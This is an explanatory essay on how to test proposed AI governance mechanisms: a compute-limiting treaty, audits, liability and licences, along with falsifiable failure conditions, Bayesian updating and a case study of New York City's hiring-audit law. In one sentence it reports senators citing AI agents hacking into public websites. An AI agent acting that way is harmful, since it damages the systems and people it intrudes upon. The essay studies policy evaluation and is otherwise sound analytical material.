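# What would count as evidence against a proposed AI governance mechanism

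## The mechanisms proposed for AI and why most are untested

AI governance is the effort by governments, companies and international bodies to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. A governance mechanism is a rule or institution meant to change what those people do, such as a treaty or a licence. Most of the mechanisms now under discussion for frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, have not been implemented. Supporters and opponents disagree about whether these mechanisms would work, and both have little evidence from practice to cite.

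In *AI Governance at the Frontier*, Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) analysed five American proposals to identify what each one assumes. The proposals came from a company, a group of civil society organisations, academic researchers, a state legislature and Congress. Most treated skilled people and sound processes as essential, but they differed on which techniques reduce the risks. If several proposals share an assumption that turns out to be false, they may all fail.

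Four kinds of mechanism are often proposed for AI: an international agreement that limits its development, audits by outsiders, liability for harm, and licences that a developer needs before training or releasing a model.

### An agreement to limit AI development

A treaty binds states, and each state then has to bind the companies on its territory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think AI developers are not on track to make very advanced AI safe, published a full draft of such a treaty in November 2025, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it is safe to do so, which they think could take decades.

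The core of the draft is a set of limits on training, the computation that produces a model. These limits are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that a chip performs.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10²² FLOP but within those limits | Needs approval and monitoring; only methods on an approved list |
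| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit for a new model. Existing models could stay in use.

A limit on training does little if violations can't be detected, so the coalition of member states would locate the world's existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. It would also forbid anyone to keep a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) At full capacity, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a banned run on unmonitored hardware would be very slow. But the same cluster could perform 10²² operations in about a week, so the chip limit alone would not stop a developer from skipping the approval for a smaller run.

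Developers can also improve AI without using more computation, by finding better algorithms, so the draft restricts research as well. States would check compliance through interviews with researchers, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

The United States and China would make up the initial Executive Council. It would decide by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body that coordinates the work. The head of that body could change the thresholds immediately if delay posed a security risk, but after thirty days the change would need the council's approval. Countries outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment. A state or group caught working towards superintelligence would first face sanctions, then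 whatever other means the members chose to disrupt the project. The draft has no fixed end date.

Scher and colleagues believe the proposed agreement would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence "if implemented today". But they call their numerical thresholds guesses and say it is hard to predict how well the verification and enforcement would work. They also cite many earlier treaties as precedent, but add that precedent shows that states can carry out such a plan, not that the plan will be effective.

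Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has described possible agreements of increasing difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have rival countries test models before release, and the hardest would set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself.

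No government has adopted the MIRI draft, and MIRI says the political will does not yet exist. The nearest thing to a negotiation is the series of meetings between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). At their meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi wanted humans to stay in charge of the technology, and Trump objected that rules might slow innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails", but China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little detail (jacquesthibs, *Trump on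 superintelligence*, 2026). None of the reported terms limits how anyone trains a model.

### Audits, liability and licences

An audit requires a developer to let someone independent examine its models or safety practices. Supporters expect outsiders to catch problems that the developer missed or kept quiet about, and they expect the developer to behave better because someone is looking. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) make this case under the motto "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested. They argue that legal protection for outside evaluators would bring out information beyond what companies choose to disclose.

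Audits are further along than the other three mechanisms. New York City already requires them for automated hiring tools. The current example at the frontier is voluntary. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, as ABC News reported. A law could make something like this compulsory. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal are pressing for a vote on a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes them as saying that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

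Under liability rules, courts can make a developer pay when its system causes harm, if certain legal conditions are met. The usual argument for liability is that a company expecting to pay for accidents will spend more on preventing them, and that victims get compensation. Officials also don't have to know in advance which precautions are right. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a current example, a House Democrat's draft bill to make it easier for people to sue AI developers for damages. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that Senate negotiators were working on related legislation that would make technology companies responsible for designing safe AI products and give federal courts a part in enforcing this.

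A licence requires a developer to satisfy an authority before training or releasing a model. Supporters say that this stops a dangerous system before it can do damage, whereas liability can only respond afterwards. The closest current example is the draft from the same Senate talks. It would give the government power to block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, an obligation known as a duty of care.

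A licence requires the developer to wait for the authority's approval, while a power to block lets the developer go ahead until the authority says no. The difference matters a good deal if the authority is slow or short of staff. The MIRI draft contains a purer licence, a rule that training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval. Real proposals often mix the four kinds of mechanism, and evidence against one part of a proposal may not count against the others.

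In mid-September 2026 the Senate measures were still under negotiation or waiting for a vote. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar then went further than any of them with a bill to ban superintelligence outright and create a federal agency for advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The prospects looked poor, as Solender reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled no action before a recess running past the November elections, and that Trump had dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax.

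### Why ordinary evaluation is hard

To test whether a drug works, researchers randomly choose which patients receive it and count how many recover in each group. Bommasani and colleagues point out that evidence-based policy has often relied on trials like this in fields such as medicine, and that AI has no comparably rigorous science of evaluation. Better science would help, but some of the difficulty comes from the subject itself.

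AI governance mechanisms are hard to test because there are very few actors to test them on. Suppose six companies build frontier models and a regulator picks three of them by lot for compulsory audits. Even if the three audited companies turned out to be the three safest, the best possible result, luck alone would produce it one time in twenty, because there are twenty ways to pick three companies out of six. A treaty is even harder to test, since there is only one world to try it in.

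Mechanisms are also hard to try out on a small scale because the actors respond to each other. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. We would learn little about a worldwide halt from such a pause, because it is a different policy.

The rarity of the harm also makes a mechanism hard to test. Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, suggested to ABC News that people might judge AI as they judge airlines, by how long it has been since the last crash. That is easy with airlines because they fly constantly and crashes are unmistakable, but the catastrophes that worry supporters of a treaty have never happened. If the yearly chance of one were 1 percent and a mechanism cut it to half a percent, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about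 95 percent with the mechanism and 90 percent without it. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore provide little evidence about whether the mechanism worked.

Smaller incidents do occur, and researchers can count them. Hawley and Blumenthal cite recent cases of AI agents hacking into public websites. But it is not obvious that a mechanism that reduces such incidents also reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

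AI technology also changes during a test. Narayanan and colleagues observe that companies release new capabilities faster than policymakers can react to them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. If that went on for three years, a run at the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. The draft treaty restricts research partly to prevent this, but the same fall in required computation affects any trial that rests on a fixed threshold. An evaluator could correctly find that the limit worked well in the first year and still know rather little about how it would work in the fourth.

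The last difficulty is that engineers usually learn from breakdowns, but some failures here would be final. Bommasani and colleagues accept that powerful AI could cause irreversible harm, though they note that experts disagree about how probable this is. Scher and colleagues hold that a breakout to superintelligence must not happen even once. On that view, the only event that would settle whether the treaty works is the breakout it is meant to prevent. A mechanism can also do lasting damage. The MIRI draft would give up the American lead in AI, and Scher and colleagues concede that it would create powers an authoritarian government could abuse. People disagree about how much evidence a government should want before it acts, but both sides have reason to fear irreversible harm.

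These difficulties affect the four mechanisms unevenly. The treaty faces all of them in full, but evaluators can repeat an audit on many models, with known faults to look for, and courts have long applied liability rules to other dangerous products.

### Falsifiable claims and disconfirming evidence

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. "Audits will make AI safer" barely qualifies, because after any accident a supporter can reply that things would have been worse without the audits. "Evaluators will find at least eight of ten faults that we hide in a model" is falsifiable, because finding only four would disprove it. Calling a claim falsifiable does not imply that it is false or even doubtful.

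Disconfirming evidence is a result that is more likely if the mechanism does not work than if it does. Suppose that in an exercise a team hides a cluster of chips and the inspectors miss it. This counts against the inspection regime because bad inspectors miss things more often than good ones, but it does not refute the regime because even good inspectors sometimes miss things. Complaints from companies about the cost of inspections are not evidence either way, since companies would probably complain whether or not the inspections worked.

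Finally, tests differ in when they take place. In AI, "deployment" usually means the release of a model, but here it means the moment when a mechanism takes effect for the parties it is meant to govern. Testing after deployment means watching what those parties do under the real rule. Testing before deployment means looking for failures while the rule is still a draft, using exercises, laboratory experiments, models or the history of similar rules. A pilot programme falls in between, because it applies the mechanism for real but only to a few parties or for a short time. The access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to outside evaluators would be close to a pilot, except that both companies volunteered.

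## Turning a proposal into a claim that can fail

People who propose a treaty or an audit law usually describe the rule in detail and name its purpose, but say much less about how the rule will achieve it. Writing down each step that has to happen in between is tedious, but it lets supporters and opponents agree in advance on what would show that the mechanism doesn't work.

### The causal chain

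A causal chain is the list of steps that must all happen for a mechanism to achieve its aim. Five steps are enough for most AI governance mechanisms: adoption of the rule, compliance by the parties, detection of breaches, a response to those breaches, and an effect on harm.

1. Name the harm that the mechanism should reduce and the people whose behaviour has to change.
2. Write down the five links for this mechanism, with who acts at each one.
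3. Attach a prediction to each link. It needs a quantity that someone can measure, a threshold, a date, and a comparison, usually with what would happen without the mechanism.
4. List the outside conditions that the predictions take for granted, such as a budget or the cooperation of chip makers.
5. Write the failure condition, meaning an observable result that would count against the mechanism, and publish it before the test.

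The claim needs a date, because without one a supporter can always say it is too early to judge. It also needs a comparison, so that a drop in incidents that would have happened anyway isn't mistaken for success. The threshold is the hardest part to justify. Ideally, it comes from asking how well one link in the mechanism has to work for the next one to matter.

The probabilities of the links multiply. If each of the five has an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain has about a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵). So someone can find every step plausible and still have good reason to expect the proposal to fail. The figure is rough because a link can hold partly. For example, a treaty that covers 90 percent of the world's chips might still provide most of its intended benefit.

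The four examples below follow this procedure. Every threshold and date in the tables is an invented illustration.

### A treaty and an audit regime

The treaty is the MIRI draft, which would limit training runs and forbid large clusters of chips outside monitored sites.

| Link | Quantity | Threshold and date | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Share of the world's AI computing power in member states | 90% by the end of 2028 | Share under any such limit today (none) |
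| Compliance | Share of existing AI chips that members have located | 95% within a year of the treaty taking effect | Manufacturers' sales records |
| Detection | Hidden clusters of 160 H100s that inspectors find | 8 of 10 within 60 days, in a trial before signature | What intelligence agencies find without inspections |
| Response | Time from a confirmed breach to sanctions | 30 days, in exercises before signature | Time that governments take over export-control breaches |
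| Effect on harm | Capability of the best model in the world | No rise in the first three years | A forecast, made before signature, of progress without the treaty |

The 60 days are based on how long a banned run would take. The largest cluster that anyone could keep unmonitored, 16 H100s, would need about two years. With 160 chips, which would cost roughly $5 million, the run would take about ten weeks, so inspectors who usually take three months to find such a cluster would arrive after the model was finished. With 1,600 chips, it would take about a week. A site that large is presumably easier to spot, but the inspectors would have very little time to find it.

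The last row measures capability rather than FLOP because better algorithms could make models more dangerous within the limit. Even capability is only a stand-in for the aim of preventing a catastrophe.

One failure condition for this treaty's verification claim would be that inspectors find seven or fewer of ten hidden 160-chip clusters within 60 days. Supporters who think a 70 percent chance of getting caught would deter most governments may be right, but they should argue for a lower threshold before the trial.

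One example of the audit regime is SB-1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. According to Narayanan and colleagues, it would have required developers to hire outside auditors to check their compliance and to send the audit reports to the state's attorney general, who could sue.

| Link | Quantity | Threshold and date | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Share of frontier developers under the duty | All of them by January 2028 | Share that hire outside auditors voluntarily |
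| Compliance | Audits in which the auditors got the access they asked for | 9 of 10 in the first year | Access under voluntary arrangements |
| Detection | Deliberately planted safety faults that auditors find | 8 of 10, in a trial by mid-2027 | The developer's own safety team, working on the same faults |
| Response | Serious findings that lead to a repair or a lawsuit | 90% within 90 days | Repair rate for faults that developers find themselves |
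| Effect on harm | Serious incidents per million users | Down by a third after two years | Similar developers outside the law |

The comparison in the detection row is important because auditors can pass the threshold without showing more skill than the developer's own team. If both find eight of ten faults, for example, the case for the auditors would rest on the response link, because an outsider's report is harder for the company to suppress.

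For the effect row, the incident count should come from a source that the audits don't influence, such as hospital records or victims' reports. Auditors who look harder will report more incidents, so using their count could make a successful regime appear to make things worse. The failure condition could be that auditors find no more planted faults than the developer's team does and that the repair rate for serious faults does not rise.

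### A liability rule and a licence

For liability, imagine a rule that makes a developer pay for harm its model causes unless it can prove that it took reasonable care.

| Link | Quantity | Threshold and date | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Share of AI injury cases that judges decide under the rule | 80% by the end of 2029 | Share that older negligence law still governs |
| Compliance | Developers' spending on preventing harm | Up by a quarter within two years | Developers in countries without the rule |
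| Detection | Injured people who identify the developer and file a claim | Half, within two years of the injury | The same share under present law |
| Response | Share of all harm that developers end up paying for | 20% by 2031 | The same share under present law |
| Effect on harm | Injuries per million users | Down by a fifth by 2031 | Countries without the rule |

The rule works through what developers expect to pay, so weak courts also reduce compliance. Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and would prevent $10 million of expected harm. A developer that cares only about money will take the precaution if it expects to pay for at least a fifth of the harm, which is where the 20 percent comes from. If half the victims file a claim and 40 percent of those recover their full losses, developers pay for 20 percent of the harm (assuming similar losses), and the precaution just breaks even. If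 only one victim in ten sues, developers pay for at most 10 percent, even if every claim succeeds in full. The rule fails its test if developers pay for less than a fifth of the harm by 2031 and their spending on prevention has not risen.

The licence comes from the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, which Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues published in April 2024. A federal body would grant developers tiered licences, depending on whether tests show that a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

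| Link | Quantity | Threshold and date | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Qualified evaluators at the licensing body | 50 by January 2028 | Number in government now |
| Compliance | Share of new frontier models released with a licence | All of them in the first year | Share that developers submit for testing voluntarily |
| Detection | Dangerous test models that evaluators refuse | 9 of 10, with at most 1 of 10 safe ones refused, by mid-2028 | Developers' own decisions about the same models |
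| Response | Time to halt an unlicensed release | 48 hours, in an unannounced drill in 2028 | Time to obtain an ordinary court order |
| Effect on harm | Novices' success at a harmless stand-in for weapons work | No higher with licensed models than without AI, each year to 2030 | Novices who have only a search engine |

The detection row needs two numbers because an authority could catch every dangerous model by refusing every model. The licence would fail if evaluators let through two or more of the ten dangerous models, or blocked two or more of the ten safe ones.

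The response row is more awkward. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the senators' framework specifies no consequences for breaking its provisions. The 48 hours in the table therefore correspond to nothing in the proposal. A supporter who tried to fill in this row honestly would find the gap without running a test at all. (The framework's drafters later turned it into a bill, which may be more specific.)

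### Popper, and the problem of the side assumption

The demand for failure conditions goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued in the 1930s that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations. Einstein's general relativity predicted that starlight passing close to the Sun would bend by about 1.75 arcseconds, twice the figure from Newtonian physics. Astronomers measured the bending during the eclipse of 1919 and could have found a different amount. By contrast, Popper thought a theory that fits every possible case is uninformative, and he gave Alfred Adler's psychology as an example. An Adlerian could use feelings of inferiority to explain both why one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and why another risks his life to save the child.

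Claims about inspections can also easily become impossible to refute. A supporter can say that inspections work because they catch cheats if inspectors find many breaches, and because they deter cheats if inspectors find none. Either explanation could be true, but someone has to say beforehand which result to expect if the mechanism works. Planting known violations helps because the number of breaches is then not in dispute.

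Forbidding something is not quite enough, however. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that no experiment tests a hypothesis alone, and the philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all of our knowledge in 1951. A prediction O follows from a hypothesis H together with side assumptions A₁, A₂ and so on. If O turns out false, we can infer only that H or at least one of the assumptions is false, not which one.

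Blaming a side assumption can be right. In the nineteenth century, astronomers saw Uranus stray from the path that Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where another planet should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that spot. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, so Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, and this time Newton's theory was wrong.

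In policy, the usual side assumption is that a law will be enforced. When a law disappoints, its supporters reply that it was never properly enforced. That reply may be true or false, though opponents tend to hear it as an excuse. We can test it by asking what else would be true if it were correct. For example, if weak enforcement is to blame, incidents should be rarer in the districts or years with more inspectors. Popper similarly accepted a new side assumption only if it made the theory easier to test.

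Naming the assumptions before the test and giving each its own threshold is better still. For example, anyone can check whether the agency employs at least 20 trained inspectors by March. If it does and the law still falls short, the law's supporters can't blame a shortage of inspectors. No list will be complete, and an excuse that nobody thought of in advance may still be true, but whoever offers it should then make a new prediction.

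### The assumptions in five AI proposals

Narayanan and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington did part of this work in their analysis of five American proposals. These were SB-1047, the senators' framework, OpenAI's account of its approach to frontier risk, a "zero trust" plan from three civil society groups, and an academic paper by 24 scholars. For each one, the researchers asked why, what, who and how to govern, then looked at whether the answers fitted together. If a proposal gives a task to an agency, for example, it assumes that the agency can do it.

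Four of the five proposals assume that government has the talent and capacity for technical work such as setting standards. Four assume that an industry of outside auditors exists and can audit AI systems, and four assume that developers can turn high-level guidance into practice. All five rely on companies disclosing information about how they develop AI. Tracing harm to a particular AI system and monitoring who uses computing power each appear in only two or three proposals. Only SB-1047 assumes that a developer can shut a model down completely (a "kill switch").

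Some of these assumptions already look doubtful. Narayanan and colleagues cite research that found some auditors lacked independence and some audit standards had a poorly defined scope. They also note that incident reporting, which three of the proposals need, has no standard form. They did not judge the merits of any proposal, and a proposal's writers may hold assumptions that it does not mention.

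The list is a good start, but most of its entries are still too vague to be proved false. "Government has sufficient talent" doesn't say what the talent must be sufficient for. A version that can fail is "By January 2028, the agency can test a new frontier model for weapons risks within 30 days, without help from its developer." The assumption about auditors could become a claim that five firms with no financial tie to any developer can each finish such an audit within 60 days. (These numbers are illustrations too.) Four proposals share each of those assumptions, so one inexpensive check would provide evidence about all four.

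*From Battlefield to Boardroom* (Janssen, 2026) offers a form for recording such checks. Janssen designed it for company boards deciding on an AI strategy, but it would suit a legislature just as well. Each assumption gets an entry with a "falsification condition", an owner who answers for the evidence, and a grade: documented, tested, inferred, asserted, contradicted or unknown. If someone withholds the evidence, the grade is "unknown", and the board treats that as a finding in itself. Janssen would also bar the strategy's owner from narrowing the scope of the review. As Janssen acknowledges, nobody has yet tried the scheme in practice, so its benefits are still only asserted.

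### Design failure and implementation failure

Once the assumptions are written down, a bad result can indicate either a design failure or an implementation failure. A design failure means that people carried out the mechanism as planned and it still did not work, while an implementation failure means that they did not carry it out as planned. An implementation failure may call for more inspectors, and a design failure may call for a different rule.

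Whether a bad result counts as a failure of the design or of its implementation depends on how much the plan specifies. If a bill says only that "the agency shall enforce this law", any weak enforcement is a departure from the plan, so the design can never fail. If the plan calls for 20 inspectors to make 40 visits a year, and they do but harm stays the same, the design has failed.

Many critics reject the distinction between a flawed design and poor enforcement when the lack of enforcement was easy to foresee. The drafters chose the agency, the budget and the penalties, so if they gave a hard job to an office with three staff, the lack of enforcement is a flaw in their design.

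This reply is right about the choice between policies. Suppose a licence would halve incidents if enforced and do nothing otherwise, but has only a 20 percent chance of enforcement. Its expected reduction is 10 percent. An audit rule that would cut incidents by 20 percent, with a 90 percent chance of enforcement, has an expected reduction of 18 percent. A government should take these odds into account and prefer the audit rule.

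But the reply goes too far as a guide to what we learn from a failure. Recording the licence only as "tried and failed" leaves out that it works where officials enforce it, which a country with a stronger regulator would want to know. Some lapses also can't be foreseen, though almost everyone will say afterwards that they saw them coming. For example, a new government may cut a budget that looked secure when the law passed.

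Supporters should have to predict enforcement as well. They would state how much harm will fall if the agency does its job, and how likely the agency is to do it with the money and powers in the bill. If the agency falls short, implementation has failed, but that failure still counts against the supporters' second forecast.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has in effect tested an audit law without failure conditions. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. It requires a yearly bias audit, defined as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use such a tool. The law took effect in July 2023, and fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

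The auditor calculates impact ratios. If a tool passes 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.7. American regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The law relies on publicity to change what employers do. Job seekers would read the audits and avoid the worse employers, federal regulators might take an interest, and employers would switch to fairer tools in response.

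For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023 to check whether the employers complied. Most of the employers had hired Cornell University graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined applicant might. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both.

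The employers that published no audit may not have broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could therefore use identical software and only one would fall under the law. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and outsiders can't see how they weigh a score. The compliance rate could have been anywhere from about 5 percent, if all 391 employers used a covered tool, to 100 percent, if only the 18 that published an audit did.

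Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They list seven possible reasons for an employer's silence, including that it has no such tool, has never heard of the law, is still waiting for an auditor, or commissioned an audit and hid the result. Of the 26 firms that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. We would expect silence from both a lawbreaker and a firm with nothing to report, so it is poor evidence against either the employer or the law.

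The published audits don't reveal much more. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Those tools may be fair, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer with bad results has a reason not to post them, because a federal discrimination case could cost far more than the city's fines.

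The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, later examined how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, published in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 percent of them never reached the department.

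The detection link therefore did badly in a fair comparison, since both teams reviewed the same documents. The 17 problems are only potential violations, but even if two-thirds of them turned out not to be violations, the department would have missed most of the rest. The result is weak evidence about employers that published no audit, however, because Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies were already known to have published one. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but given the state of the hotline, it would probably have seen little evidence either way.

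Some of these were clearly failures of implementation. The hotline misdirected callers, which nobody had planned, and the department failed to use its enforcement workbook or the city technology experts available to it. The employers' discretion over scope and the lack of a central register of audits are design faults, because the rules were meant to work that way.

The reliance on complaints is harder to classify as a failure of design or of implementation. Wright and colleagues say the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. If so, the design failed, because it relied on complaints from applicants, who can rarely tell whether a covered tool has scored them. But Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's view that the law allowed proactive enforcement and the department rarely tried it, which would make this an implementation failure. The two accounts may be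 compatible if the department was free to search public websites but could not demand internal records. However, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) says the department's commissioner has subpoena power, but in a passage about the city's general consumer protection law.

Better drafting would have made the law's failure visible. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer uses it, and put all audits in one public place. Requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses such a tool would go further, because an employer that declared nothing would then be breaking the law.

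The city may yet find out how much of the trouble was weak enforcement. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full, but declined to investigate why there were so few complaints or to create a process for finding violations without relying on them. Since then it has gained money, staff, a research division and a more aggressive commissioner, and WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. The most useful step for either the department or the researchers doing the study would be to pick 50 silent employers at random and establish what software they use and how. If nearly all have no covered tool, the low number of audits was not a sign of lawbreaking. If half have a covered tool and no audit, the law has failed at the compliance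 link.

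## How far a bad result should lower confidence

When inspectors fail a trial that both sides accepted beforehand, confidence in the treaty should fall. Under Bayes' rule, how far it should fall depends on how confident people were before the trial and how much more often bad designs fail such trials than good ones do.

### Bayes' rule

Call a design sound if it would achieve its aim when people carry it out as planned. The odds that it is sound are the probability that it is sound divided by the probability that it isn't, so a 50 percent chance means odds of 1 to 1. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result if the design is sound, divided by the probability of the same result if it is unsound. The rule is then a single multiplication:

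odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

Suppose a design has a 50 percent chance of being sound, and that sound designs fail a test 10 percent of the time while unsound ones fail it 70 percent of the time. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 10/70, or 1/7, so the odds that the design is sound become 1 to 7, and confidence falls to 12.5 percent. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 90/30, or 3, and raises confidence to 75 percent. The pass changes confidence less because 30 percent of unsound designs also pass.

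Failing a weaker test should lower confidence much less. If sound designs fail 40 percent of the time and unsound ones 60 percent, a failure lowers confidence only from 50 to 40 percent. A result that is equally likely whether the design is sound or unsound has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's confidence. The silence of most New York employers about their hiring software was close to such a result.

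People who start from different places will still disagree afterwards. After a failure in the stronger test, a supporter who began at 90 percent should drop to 56 percent, and an opponent who began at 20 percent should drop to about 3. They can nevertheless agree on the likelihood ratio. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, therefore suggest that researchers can publish the ratio and let readers supply their own starting point. (Whether 12.5 percent is low enough to abandon a mechanism also depends on what waiting would cost.)

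The 10 and 70 percent are invented, but sometimes we can calculate such figures. In the trial where inspectors must find at least eight of ten hidden clusters of chips, suppose a sound regime has a 90 percent chance of finding each cluster and an unsound one has a 60 percent chance. The sound regime would fail the trial 7 percent of the time and the unsound one 83 percent. Someone who starts out 50 percent confident that the regime is sound, and hears only that the inspectors failed, should drop to 8 percent. If they hear that the inspectors found exactly seven clusters, they should drop only to 21 percent, and if the inspectors found eight, they should rise only to 62 percent. Finding only three would be almost conclusive evidence that the regime is unsound. Whoever runs such a trial should therefore publish the number of clusters found as well as whether the inspectors passed.

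"Unsound" also covers many faults, and a test may expose only some of them. Fairfield and Charman give the example of a murder suspect's glove found at the crime scene. If the suspect is innocent, the glove is very surprising if the killer was a stranger, but much less so if the killer was a bitter former spouse who could have planted it. They recommend comparing a hypothesis with specific rivals instead of with the bare claim that it is false.

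Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that an inspection regime is sound, a 25 percent chance that its inspectors can't recognise a hidden cluster, and a 25 percent chance that they can recognise one but governments will keep them out of military sites. A regime with unskilled inspectors would pass a trial in civilian warehouses 10 percent of the time, and in either of the other cases the regime would pass 90 percent of the time. After a pass, the chance that the regime is sound rises to 64 percent, but the chance that governments will shut the inspectors out, which the trial could not detect, also rises from 25 to 32 percent.

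### The four tests of case-study research

Political scientists often have only one case to study, such as a tax reform, and search its records for evidence that favours one explanation over another. This method is called process tracing. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests for such evidence, adapted from earlier work by Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett.

Suppose the claim is that audits lead developers to repair safety faults. An auditor's remark that developers seem to take the audits seriously is a straw in the wind, which slightly favours the claim. A hoop test checks for something that must be true if the claim is, such as that the engineers receive the audit reports. Failing this test nearly rules the claim out, though passing it proves little. A smoking gun would be an internal memo ordering a release to be delayed because of an audit finding. Such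 a memo would be hard to explain if audits had no influence, but its absence proves little because many companies would never write one.

A doubly decisive test gives strong evidence about a claim whether the claim passes or fails. For example, auditors could find twenty planted faults and report ten of them, chosen at random. If the developer repairs the reported faults and leaves the others, that is strong evidence that reporting leads to repairs, and if it treats both groups alike, that is strong evidence against the claim.

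Each test has two likelihood ratios, one for finding the evidence and one for not finding it. The probabilities in this table are illustrative.

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true / false | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found | Confidence, starting from 50%: found / not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% / 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 | 60% / 40% |
| Hoop | 95% / 50% | 1.9 | 0.10 | 66% / 9% |
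| Smoking gun | 50% / 5% | 10 | 0.53 | 91% / 34% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% / 5% | 19 | 0.05 | 95% / 5% |

Most of the checks that a legislature can make before a law takes effect are hoop tests, meaning that failing one rules a mechanism out but passing one doesn't show that it will work. For example, an agency can't enforce a licence without trained inspectors, but plenty of well-staffed agencies enforce their rules badly. Collier notes that social science rarely offers a single doubly decisive test, which would confirm one explanation and rule out the others, and that several pieces of weak evidence, known as straws in the wind, can add up to important evidence.

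The category of a test often depends on what the investigator assumes. Collier's example is a Sherlock Holmes story in which someone has killed a racehorse trainer with a savage blow, and one suspect is a timid man. If we assume a timid man would never do such a thing, he fails a hoop test and is no longer a suspect. If we think it merely unlikely, his timidity is straw-in-the-wind evidence, which only slightly weakens the case against him.

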